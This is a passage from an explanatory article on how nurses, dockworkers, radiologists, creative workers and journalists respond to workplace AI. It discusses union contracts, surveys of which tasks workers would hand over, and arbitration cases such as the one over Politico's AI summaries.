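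Some of the nurses' distrust is well founded. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one in eight of those it flagged had the condition. Nurses have to respond to every alert, and they neglect other patients while they do. Epic has since revised the program.

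The union wants nurses to be able to overrule such systems and wants a say before hospitals introduce them. When nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike in January 2026, limits on AI were among their demands, alongside staffing and health benefits.

Dockworkers object more directly to losing jobs. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at ports on the American east and Gulf coasts, broke off contract talks over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that identified lorries and let them in without a union member. In October about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days. Their new contract, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment and requires employers to agree with the union on staffing before they introduce other labour-saving technology.

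This limit is stricter than any that actors or writers have won against generative AI, and it has nothing to do with art, training data or plausible falsehoods. But dockworkers have sometimes accepted machines for a price. In 1960 the west coast union let employers mechanise in return for about $29 million towards early retirement and guaranteed pay. The fund mainly helped people who already worked on the docks.

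### What radiologists ask for

Radiologists also face software that can do part of their job, but their professional bodies mostly ask for better software and a say in how hospitals use it. In 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on buying and running AI. They want hospitals to test a program on their own patients before relying on it and keep checking it afterwards, because a new scanner or a different mix of patients can make it less accurate. The American College of Radiology runs a scheme that recognises hospitals that do this.

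They are much less welcoming to software that works alone. In 2020 the college and the Radiological Society of North America told the American regulator that it was too early to let AI read scans without a doctor. Patient safety is a good reason for that position, but the position also protects radiologists' jobs, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each motive matters.

The table compares the groups on four points. The entries are generalisations, and conditions vary between employers.

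| Group | Who controls the tool? | Who signs off? | Is pay tied to output? | Built from their work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | Studio, but it can't make them write with it | Studio | Yes, by script | Yes, according to the union |
| Screen and game actors | Producer, with consent for replicas | Producer | Yes, by day, session or line | Yes for replicas |
| Illustrators and translators | Often the client | Client | Yes, by commission | Mostly |
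| Nurses | Hospital | Nurse or doctor, though not always for staffing | No | Partly, from notes they write |
| Dockworkers | Port operator | Port operator | Partly, through payments linked to cargo | No |
| Radiologists | Hospital, usually with their advice | Radiologist | Often, by reading | Yes, from their reports |

The last two columns predict the reactions poorly. Radiologists are often paid by output, and the software was trained on their reports, yet their societies are the most welcoming of the six groups. The gate in Mobile was not trained on dockworkers' labour, yet they are the most hostile. Radiologists stand out because they help choose the tool and sign the result.

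Having the final sign-off is not enough to make workers welcome a tool. Translators who correct machine drafts have the final say over the wording, but many resent the work because somebody else decided to use the machine and lowered the fee. Control over whether and how to use the tool seems to matter more. Radiologists also have less to fear because they are well paid and in short supply. Six groups are too few to show how much of their goodwill comes from that.

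### Which tasks workers would hand over

Unions speak for whole occupations, but *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University, surveyed individual workers about their own tasks. The survey covered 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, and their answers on 844 tasks were compiled into a database called WORKBank. Participants considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job to automation, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task.

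Workers on average favoured automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks. In arts, design and media the figure was only 17.1 per cent. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work. In the largest group of occupations, workers preferred an equal partnership between person and machine.

People who enjoyed a task were less willing to hand it over to AI, but the correlation was weak, and many would give up tasks they liked or keep ones they didn't. Fear for their jobs had a similar weak correlation with their answers. When participants talked about AI in their work, just over a quarter expressed worries. Of those, 45 per cent said they didn't trust it to do the work properly, and 23 per cent feared that it would replace them. Only about 6 per cent of all participants, then, raised replacement without being asked about it.

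Enjoyment may help explain why creative workers object so strongly, since many accepted low pay to do work they like. Ranjit and colleagues found that the tasks most exposed to AI are also the ones that workers associate with creativity and happiness. If that is right, AI is improving fastest at some of the work that people least want to give away. But the Stanford survey covered only occupations that involve a computer, so it can't show what dockworkers or nurses would want.

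In a Gallup survey from early 2026, nearly half of American employees who had AI tools at work but didn't use them said they preferred their present way of working. Around four in ten had ethical objections, and similar proportions worried about privacy or didn't think AI could help with their job. Some who prefer familiar methods may be good at their jobs and see no reason to change.

Headlines make refusing to use AI sound more aggressive than it is. One article reported that nearly a third of workers admit to "sabotaging" their company's AI, but the survey it drew on counted refusing to use AI tools as sabotage. The survey was by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses.

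### How well the contract rules have held up

The clearest test so far comes from journalism. The staff contract at the news organisation Politico requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that materially affects their jobs, according to Press Gazette. The contract also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It also launched a tool for subscribers that generated 500-word reports citing its journalists' articles.

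The union took the company to arbitration and won. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found Politico hadn't given proper notice and nobody had edited the output, which contained factual errors. He wrote that if the goal is speed at the cost of accuracy, "AI is the clear winner". The breach concerned notice, bargaining and standards, and the union didn't have to show that anyone had lost a job. The rules worked, but the company didn't agree to close both products until May 2026, 21 months after the convention, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

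SAG-AFTRA has objected to an AI voice replica that was used with permission. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, with the consent of Jones's estate. The union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, complaining that the company had replaced work done by its members without bargaining. Other actors had voiced Vader in games, and the estate's consent did not protect their work.

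The film and television rules are largely untested. No published arbitration award appears to have applied the writers' AI article or set a value for a synthetic performer. Studios could be complying, or violations could be hard to detect. A writer can't easily tell whether an executive's outline came from ChatGPT, and depends on the studio to disclose it. Enforcement is also limited, because under the 2023 contract an actor whose replica appears without consent can win money in arbitration but can't have the scene removed.

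Many workers have no such contract to enforce. Columbia Journalism Review cites a 2022 Pew survey in which about one in six American journalists belonged to a union. It also describes one of the stronger contracts, in which ABC News promised not to lay off current employees because of generative AI. That promise wouldn't stop the network from leaving a junior post empty or replacing someone with software that isn't generative.
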